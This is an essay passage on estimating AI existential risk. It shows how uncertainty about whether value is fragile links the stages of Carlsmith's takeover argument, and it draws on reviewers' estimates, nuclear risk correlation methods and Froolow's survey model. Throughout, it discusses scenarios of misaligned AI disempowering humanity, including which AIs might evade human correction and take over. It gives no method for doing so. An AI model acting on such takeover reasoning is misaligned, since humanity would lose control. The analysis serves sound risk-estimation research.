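General pessimism could also explain why someone's estimates for different stages are correlated. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament on threats to humanity, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to its *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. F can't explain why someone worries more about nuclear war. A gloomy temperament or low confidence in governments could, and either could also raise someone's numbers throughout Carlsmith's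 list.

We can't learn much about L from the tournament. Its main question about AI catastrophe was whether AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median probability given for this happening by 2100 was 12% among experts and about 2% among superforecasters. Two people who both answered 12% could disagree completely about whether the survivors' future would be worth anything.

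Belief in sudden jumps in AI abilities would also link the stages. If abilities jump, safety methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones, so alignment is harder. People would also have less time to respond to a failure, so disempowerment is more likely. This fits the nine reviews somewhat better than F does. F is most directly about what a future is worth, so if disagreement about F were behind the pattern, we'd expect the catastrophe numbers to move with the others. Instead, the clearest link is between the two premises that a sudden jump would affect. (The catastrophe answers are bunched towards the top of the scale, though, so a real link could be hard to see.)

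In the published summary, five of the twelve reviewers' objections mention warning shots, early failures that are frightening but survivable. Kokotajlo thought that a lot of people's optimism was based on expecting such warnings, or was correlated with it, and Nanda wanted a separate premise for warning shots. Someone who expects useful warnings has a reason to lower several of the probabilities, whatever they think about the fragility of value.

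### Correlation between people and dependence within a model

Even a larger sample of reviewers wouldn't show how one person's uncertainty about F links the stages, which is what the three-stage example described. A correlation between reviewers measures how answers vary from person to person, and either kind of correlation can exist without the other.

If ten people all give F a probability of 50% and condition correctly, each will answer 0.5, 0.46 and 0.872 for the three stages. Their answers will show no correlation between stages because they are identical, even though F links the stages in each person's model. If instead one person is certain that F is true and another is certain that it is false, the first will answer 0.8, 0.5 and 0.95, and the second will answer 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35. The first person's numbers are higher at every stage, so the answers are correlated across the two people,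 but uncertainty about F doesn't link the stages for either of them.

The correlation between people matters when combining their estimates. If you think each of the nine reviewers is equally likely to have the right model of the whole problem, you can multiply each reviewer's probabilities for premises 3 to 6, which take the first two premises as given, and then average the nine products. This gives 20%. Averaging the reviewers' answers to each premise first (52%, 58%, 53% and 84%) and then multiplying gives 13%.

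These totals are, by coincidence, almost the same as in the three-stage example, and the shortcut goes wrong for a similar reason. It pairs Kokotajlo's view of alignment with Thorstad's view of disempowerment, a combination that neither of them believes. The correction is the same whether the reviewers differ over F, warning shots or anything else, so we can apply it without knowing why they differ.

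### Why Aschenbrenner and Tarsney gave lower numbers for catastrophe

The reviewers' written reasons are better evidence about F than the correlations are. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) put the probability of catastrophe at 50%, the lowest estimate among the nine. He thought people would fight hard to stop an AI with fundamentally bad goals, and would probably succeed. The AIs that took over would therefore mostly be ones whose goals were only slightly off, because nobody would have tried very hard to stop them.

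In his example, an AI maximises GDP. It understands what GDP is, so it doesn't just falsify the statistics, and since GDP is a fairly good proxy for human welfare, things go fairly well, though the AI might neglect opera. He compared the most likely result to a political party you dislike winning power. He thought such an AI might even do better than present-day society, which he didn't consider very well aligned with human welfare either.

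Carlsmith replied that correction wouldn't be so easy. He expected that in most cases where humans lost power, they would have wanted to stop it but couldn't. He also explicitly appealed to value fragility. He guessed that maximising GDP to an extreme would break its present connection with welfare, leaving a future he wouldn't like very much. He was more worried about an AI whose goals had nothing to do with what people ultimately care about than about an evil one.

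If Aschenbrenner's argument about which AIs take over is right, F matters *more* at the last stage. In the earlier example, training leaves a severe error with probability 0.3 and a slight one with probability 0.6. If people stop nine in ten of the severely misaligned AIs but half of the slightly misaligned ones take over, ten out of eleven takeovers are near misses, carried out by slightly misaligned AIs. The earlier example put the chance of a nearly worthless future at 0.95 after a severe error and 0.30 after a slight one, so the probability of loss given takeover is 0.36. If F were certain and covered the slight errors, that probability would be about 0.95. Anyone who expects mostly near misses therefore has to take a view on F.

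Aschenbrenner's second reason for the 50% was that the AI's values might be better than ours. He argued that evolution, though crude, produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, so training might do the same. Since he saw no way to tell in advance whether the AI's values would be better, he halved the probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith doubted that training a system to maximise clicks on a website would give it anything like human morality. The two disagreed about how accurately training can aim at the right values, and about which values are right. Someone could accept F and still agree with Aschenbrenner that AIs might hit the small target of good values, or that humans might miss it.

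It's also unclear what event his 50% is conditional on. He wrote that his 20% for disempowerment mostly covered catastrophic cases and left out subtle misalignment, and that he would have given catastrophe a lower number if he had included the subtle cases. If the 20% already excludes most of those cases, his argument about near misses can't do much to justify the 50%, which has to rest mostly on his argument about better values. Suppose he had used a broader definition and given disempowerment 40%, as Carlsmith did. He would have needed to put catastrophe at 25% to keep the same product, so both of his entries in the table would change without any change in his opinion of the risk.

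Garfinkel had trouble with the same premise. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he said he was still unsure which outcomes counted as the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He asked whether the world of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which is run by computer emulations of human minds, would count, and could see a case for either answer. Carlsmith said he tended to think of such emulations as human, but he called it an edge case if they gained power through a series of voluntary trades that most people wouldn't have wanted on reflection. Reviewers who draw this line in different places are estimating the probabilities of different events, at both the disempowerment stage and the next.

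Tarsney gave catastrophe a probability of 80%. According to the summary of his review, he found it plausible that, in the scenarios where AIs disempower humans, humans should have given them power but didn't. He was doubting whether a takeover would be a loss, which bears on F less directly than the GDP example does. For instance, an AI's own interests could give it a good claim to power even if a future optimised for slightly wrong values would be worth very little.

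## Building an estimate that includes fragility explicitly

Carlsmith's reviewers gave probabilities for his premises but not for F, so readers can only guess how much each number depends on F. An estimator can avoid this by including F as a separate uncertain claim. The arithmetic is the same as in the three-stage example, and most of the effort goes into defining the terms before giving any numbers.

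### The procedure

1. State F as a definite claim, including the metric for "slightly wrong" and the level of optimisation.
2. Give each stage one meaning and keep it throughout.
3. Estimate every stage twice, once supposing that F is true and once supposing that it is false. Each time, take the earlier stages as having happened.
4. Multiply the stages within each case.
5. Average the two totals, weighting them by the probability of F.
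6. Repeat step 5 with other probabilities for F.

For step 1, an estimator might call an AI's values slightly wrong if they disagree with the intended values on at most 1% of a broad sample of ordinary decisions. F could then be the claim that if an AI with such values used most of the resources within its reach to get the best outcome by its own standards, the future would usually be worth less than 0.05 on a scale where the best realistic future is worth 1. Someone who instead defined "slightly wrong" as an error of at most 1% of the scale on every option would have to give their version of F a probability near zero, because of the 2ε bound.

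Step 3 requires two probabilities for each stage instead of the usual one, so a three-stage estimate needs six, plus one for F. Keeping the two cases separate until step 5 avoids the impossible combinations that come from multiplying averages, in which F is true at one stage and false at another.

### The same problem in nuclear risk analysis

Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents face a similar problem. Suppose an accident requires two valves of the same type to rupture. One valve's rupture doesn't cause the other to rupture, but the engineers don't know exactly how often valves of this type rupture, and if the true rate is higher than they think, it is higher for both. They call this link the state-of-knowledge correlation because it comes from their uncertainty about the rate.

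For example, suppose two valves have the same chance of rupturing, which is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. The chance that both rupture is the average of the squared rates, 1% and 0.0001%, or about 0.5%. Squaring the average rate of 5.05% gives only about 0.26%, because it treats the two valves' rates as independent.

Analysts usually work this out by simulation. In each run they draw one possible rupture rate and use it for both valves. If they drew a separate rate for each valve, many runs would contain a good valve and a bad valve of the same type, and the average would fall back to 0.26%. An estimator should likewise draw F once and use the result at every stage. Since F has only two possible values, the estimator can calculate a total for each and average them instead of running a simulation.

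The correction for correlation can be large. Kim, Park and Jang (2014), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Interfacing Systems LOCA Frequency*, studied an accident in which reactor coolant bursts into a low-pressure system at a standard type of Korean plant. The most likely path requires two motor-operated valves to rupture and a relief valve to stay shut. Treating the two rupture rates as independent gave about one accident in 560 million years of operation. Including their correlation gave about one in 2 million years, a rate 286 times as high.

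The factor is large because the rupture rate was so uncertain. In the plant data, the rate was assumed to follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with an error factor of 50, meaning the 95th percentile is 50 times the median. For two valves, the correction is e^(σ²), where σ = ln(50) / 1.645 ≈ 2.38, or about 286. With newer data and a different distribution, Kim and colleagues found a factor of only 4.3. They credit the idea to George Apostolakis and Stanley Kaplan's 1981 paper *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations*.

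F can't have nearly that large an effect on estimates like Carlsmith's, because the stage probabilities aren't small enough. If two stages each have an average probability of 40%, the chance of both is at most 40%, which is 2.5 times the 16% that independence would give.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains how plant operators should handle the correlation in its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (probabilistic risk assessments), published in 2009. The 2017 revision tells operators to include the correlation's effect or justify leaving it out as negligible. The same rule would be sensible for F. For example, an estimator who expects training to aim very badly could justify leaving F out of M, because misalignment is then almost certain either way.

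Wilson and Hunt (2000) argued that the correction overstates the risk when two components merely take their failure rates from the same data, and that assuming no correlation is more realistic. The right treatment depends on why the rate is uncertain. If some valves of a given type are sound and others are badly made, two valves can have different rates, so the analyst should draw a rate for each. The analyst should draw one rate for both if all the valves are alike and nobody knows how good they are.

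F looks more like the second case, since a claim with a fixed definition can't be true at one stage and false at the next. But value might be fragile to some kinds of error and robust to others. If different kinds of error mattered at different stages, a single draw would overstate the link between the stages.

### Splitting Carlsmith's 5%

To apply the procedure to Carlsmith's 2021 figures, suppose F has a probability of 0.5. His first two premises have little to do with fragility, so their combined probability of 0.52 is the same whether or not F is true. His fourth and fifth premises can form a single stage, failure leading to disempowerment, with a probability of 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26. The figures with and without F are invented, since Carlsmith didn't split his estimate this way.

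| | F is true | F is false | Carlsmith's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two premises | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Failure leading to disempowerment | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Catastrophe | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Total | 9.3% | 1.0% | 5.1% |

The average of 9.3% and 1.0% is 5.1%, the same as Carlsmith's total. The split also reproduces his probability at each stage. Alignment difficulty averages 0.40. If alignment is difficult, belief in F rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so the next stage has a probability of 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.26. If disempowerment follows, belief in F rises to about 0.87, which gives a probability of 0.95 for catastrophe.

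An estimator could make two mistakes here. Averaging each row before multiplying gives 0.52 × 0.40 × 0.22 × 0.84, or 3.8%, which is too low. Multiplying correctly but then weighting the two totals by the updated belief of 0.87 gives 8.2%, which is too high. The correct weight in step 5 is the probability the estimator gave F before supposing that anything had gone wrong. F makes misalignment and takeover more likely, which already raises the total for a world where F is true, so using 0.87 would count that effect twice.

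With the two columns fixed, the total is 1.8% if F has a probability of 10% and 8.4% if it has a probability of 90%.

Many other splits fit Carlsmith's figures equally well. If F makes no difference to any stage, both totals are 5.1%. If it affects only catastrophe, with a probability of 1.00 when F is true and 0.90 when it is false, the totals are 5.4% and 4.9%. For a more extreme split, the last three stages could be 0.75, 0.27 and 0.96 with F, and 0.05, 0.11 and 0.58 without it. The totals are then 10.1% and 0.2%. (With F at 0.5, neither total can be above 10.3%, since that would already make the average too high.)

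Nobody can work out Carlsmith's view of F from the numbers he published. The split also doesn't support his 5.1% estimate, because anyone can find figures that match a total they already have. An estimator who wants to use the procedure to test a total, rather than just describe it, should fill in both columns before calculating the total they imply.

### From a probability to an expected loss

In the last row of the table, catastrophe either happens or doesn't. To estimate how much value is at risk, we can stop at disempowerment and multiply its probability by the loss from takeover, h − a. That probability is 0.52 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.094 if F is true and 0.52 × 0.20 × 0.14 = 0.015 if F is false. The losses below are the invented figures from the earlier comparison of near misses with human-run futures. If F is false, the loss is 0.30 in both rows.

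| | Loss from takeover if F is true | Expected loss if F is true | Expected loss if F is false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F also lowers the human-run future | 0.19 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| F lowers only the future after takeover | 0.79 | 0.074 | 0.004 | 0.039 |

The average loss is therefore about 1% of the value of the best realistic future if F also applies to humans, and about 4% if it doesn't. Both rows use the same probabilities of disempowerment and of F, but the second loss is three and a half times as large. An estimator who has carefully worked out P(F) and every stage may still be wrong by that factor if they haven't decided what F implies about humans. Someone who gives the two rows equal weight should use 2.5%.

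The probability of F also matters more in the second row than in the first. Raising it from 10% to 90% increases the expected loss from 0.006 to 0.016 in the first row and from 0.011 to 0.067 in the second.

These losses assume that every AI that takes over is a near miss, which doesn't fit the catastrophe figures very well. If F is false, a near miss keeps a good part of the future's value, so a 0.69 chance of catastrophe suggests that most AIs that take over have values far from human ones. If 70% of them do, and the futures they produce are worth nothing, the expected losses rise slightly, to 0.014 and 0.042. The gap between the two rows remains because it comes mostly from the value of the human-run future, which both kinds of AI would destroy.

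### Froolow's survey model

Froolow's *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also carries uncertainty through Carlsmith's stages, but treats the stages as independent. Froolow asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for probabilities at stages based on Carlsmith's. In each of 5,000 runs, the model picked a respondent at random for each stage, used that person's probability, and multiplied the results. One run might combine one person's view of alignment with another's view of whether humans could contain a misaligned AI.

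About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, and gave a headline figure of 1.6%. Froolow reasoned that a low probability at one stage greatly reduces the product, and a high probability at another stage can't raise it back. For example, four stages at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth stage at 100% doesn't change the result.

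That's true of a typical run, but it doesn't lower the average. When a model draws the stages independently, the plain average of its runs is the product of the stages' average probabilities. Multiplying those averages is the shortcut that goes wrong when F links the stages. Froolow's plain average was about 9.6%. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, which gives much more weight to very low results. A commenter pointed out that 7.6% of the runs gave a risk above 35%. These runs alone imply an overall probability of at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, so 1.6% can't be the chance of catastrophe if the runs correctly describe what we should believe.

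Froolow acknowledged that the method handles correlated stages badly, and critics focused on this. One imagined two people, Aida and Bjorn, whose views deserve equal weight. Aida gives each of six stages 10%, which multiplies to one in a million, while Bjorn gives each stage 99%, which multiplies to 94%. Averaging their totals gives 47%. Drawing each stage at random from one or the other gives an average of only 2.6%, because nearly every run includes at least one of Aida's 10% estimates. The critic thought such a wide disagreement probably came from different models of the world rather than six unrelated differences of opinion.

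Froolow replied that the survey answers were correlated more than chance would explain, but mostly at the alignment stage, so that independence was still a reasonable assumption. Another commenter suggested comparing the model with what happens when each respondent's answers stay together. Froolow did this and got a plain average of about 17.3%, compared with 9.6% when the model mixed the answers. (Some respondents skipped questions, which may explain part of the gap.)

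Froolow didn't think this mattered much when the uncertainty covered several orders of magnitude. That may be fair for someone who only wants to know whether a low-risk world is plausible, but a method that nearly halves the average isn't a good way to estimate the overall probability.

Froolow's better point is that an average can leave out useful information. In reply to a critic, Froolow describes buying a house with a 10% chance of fire each year, then learning that a bad electrician wired some of the houses nearby. Houses he wired have a 50% risk and the others have a 1% risk, so no house has a 10% risk, and the owner should find out who wired theirs. Likewise, an estimator should report the 9.3% and the 1.0% along with the 5.1% average, which is still the right number for a bet made today.

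Critics also warned against reading too much into a split. A 10% risk could be split into an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, or into a one-in-ten chance of 99.1% and a nine-in-ten chance of 0.1%. The commenter who gave this example recommended splitting a risk by things that nobody can change, then asking how much an intervention would help in each case. F is suitable because no laboratory can make value less fragile, but aiming accuracy is not, because developers can work on it.

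### Adding other variables

Poor aim, sudden jumps in AI abilities and incompetent institutions could also link the stages. A Bayesian network can represent several such factors at once. It is a diagram with arrows from each variable to those that directly depend on it, and a table of each variable's probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. The procedure with two cases is a small Bayesian network in which F points to every stage and each stage points to the later ones.

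The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project is a much larger attempt to map how the steps towards an AI catastrophe depend on one another. It builds on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's 2019 map of the arguments. Froolow expected it to address questions about model structure that a single chain of stages leaves open.

Adding one variable, how accurately developers aim, can change the answer. Suppose developers are equally likely to aim badly or fairly well, whether or not F is true. The probabilities of misalignment come from the earlier table on aiming accuracy, and the probability of takeover is 0.3 throughout. After a takeover, the chance of a nearly worthless future is 0.99 if developers aimed badly. If they aimed fairly well, it is 0.95 with F and 0.30 without it.

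| Training aims | Total if F is true | Total if F is false |
|---|---|---|
| Badly | 0.99 × 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.294 | 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.282 |
| Fairly well | 0.90 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.257 | 0.30 × 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.027 |
| Average | 0.275 | 0.155 |

F adds about one percentage point to the risk if developers aim badly, and 23 points if they aim fairly well. An estimate split only by F would show a 12-point difference, but not that most of it comes from the case where developers aim fairly well.

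Splitting the estimate by whether F is true prevents an error that can still occur within one of the cases. If F is false, the average probability of misalignment is 0.625, and the average probability of loss is 0.645. Multiplying these two averages by 0.3 gives 0.121, but the correct figure is 0.155, because misalignment is evidence that developers aimed badly, which makes loss more likely. Within each case, the estimator has to revise their estimate of aiming accuracy to account for misalignment, just as they would have to revise their probability of F if they hadn't split the estimate.

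A larger network needs more probabilities. Three yes-or-no background variables have eight combinations, so three stages could need 24 probabilities, plus one for each background variable, or 27 in all. The procedure with F alone needs seven. Leaving out arrows reduces the number, but every missing arrow is an assumption that one variable doesn't directly affect another. Someone who mainly wants to know how fragility affects a total should probably start with two cases, then add a variable only if it strongly affects at least two stages within the same case.

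### Whether F can have a probability

F may seem too vague to use in an estimate. Nobody can run the experiment that would settle it, people don't agree about what the right values are, and two estimators who both put F at 50% may be thinking of different errors.

This is a strong objection to an F without a metric. Once the estimator has completed step 1, F is still very hard to judge, but it's about as clear as Carlsmith's sixth premise, which requires a view on what a world run by AIs would be worth. Anyone who puts 95% on that premise has already made some judgement about slightly wrong values, and leaving F out only makes that judgement harder for a reader to find.

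A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* objected to probabilities of probabilities in general, arguing that if you think there's a 40% chance that a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, and a 60% chance that the candidate has a 45% chance, you just think the candidate has a 55% chance. Another commenter replied that the two levels can be informative if you specify what the first one is about. In this procedure, the first level is the probability that F is true, and separating the levels shows how much the estimate for each stage would change if you learned that it was.

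Even with a clear definition, an estimator may have no idea whether to give F 30% or 70%. NRC cautions that uncertainty expressed only as a range is hard to carry through a full risk model. It can be done here because the total changes linearly with the probability of F. Carlsmith's split gives totals of 3.5% and 6.8% at the ends of that range. If both would lead to the same decision, the estimator doesn't need to choose between them. This doesn't help if the estimator is equally unsure about the figures within the two columns.

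F may also be a matter of degree. The estimator could then use three cases, such as value being fragile to most small errors, fragile only when something is left out, or robust. The calculation is the same, with three totals to average instead of two.

### Whether people can estimate both cases

Even if F is clear enough, people may be bad at answering the questions in step 3. Someone who has believed for years that value is fragile may find it very hard to say how likely takeover would be if value weren't fragile. The superforecasters' answers suggest that some people have trouble even with ordinary conditional probabilities.

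A few checks can catch the worst mistakes. If F makes a stage more likely, an estimator's overall estimate for that stage should lie between their estimate assuming F is false and their estimate assuming F is true.

It also helps to check which answers most affect the total. In the split of Carlsmith's estimate, halving the probability of catastrophe without F, from 0.69 to about 0.35, lowers the total only from 5.1% to 4.9%. Halving the probability of disempowerment with F, from 0.30 to 0.15, lowers it to 2.8%. An estimator who finds it hard to imagine a takeover in a world where value is robust can therefore be far wrong about that world without changing the total much. The expected loss depends a little more than the total does on the answers without F, but still much less than it depends on the answers with F.

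Someone who can't estimate the two cases can still give limits. Tucker, Ginzburg and Oberkampf contributed to a report that summarises methods for risk assessments in which analysts have little information about how the variables depend on one another. A simple limit uses only the average probabilities of the stages, which were 0.40, 0.22 and 0.84 in Carlsmith's split. The average of the stages' product can't be larger than the smallest of these, 0.22, so after multiplying by 0.52 for the first two premises, the total can't be above 11.4%. If the estimator knows nothing about the links between stages, the total could be as low as zero. If they assume that F never makes any stage less likely, and that nothing else links the stages, it can't be below 3.8%. The range from 3.8% to 11.4% is wide but narrower than Carlsmith's own range of 0.1% to 40%, which also allowed for uncertainty about the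 stages themselves.

None of these checks can show that the figures are right. Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, argued that quantitative methods complement older approaches to safety and that peer review is an essential part of using them. Reviewers of an AI risk estimate would need to see both columns, because from the 5.1% alone they can't tell whether they disagree with the estimator about how likely F is or about what would happen if F were true.
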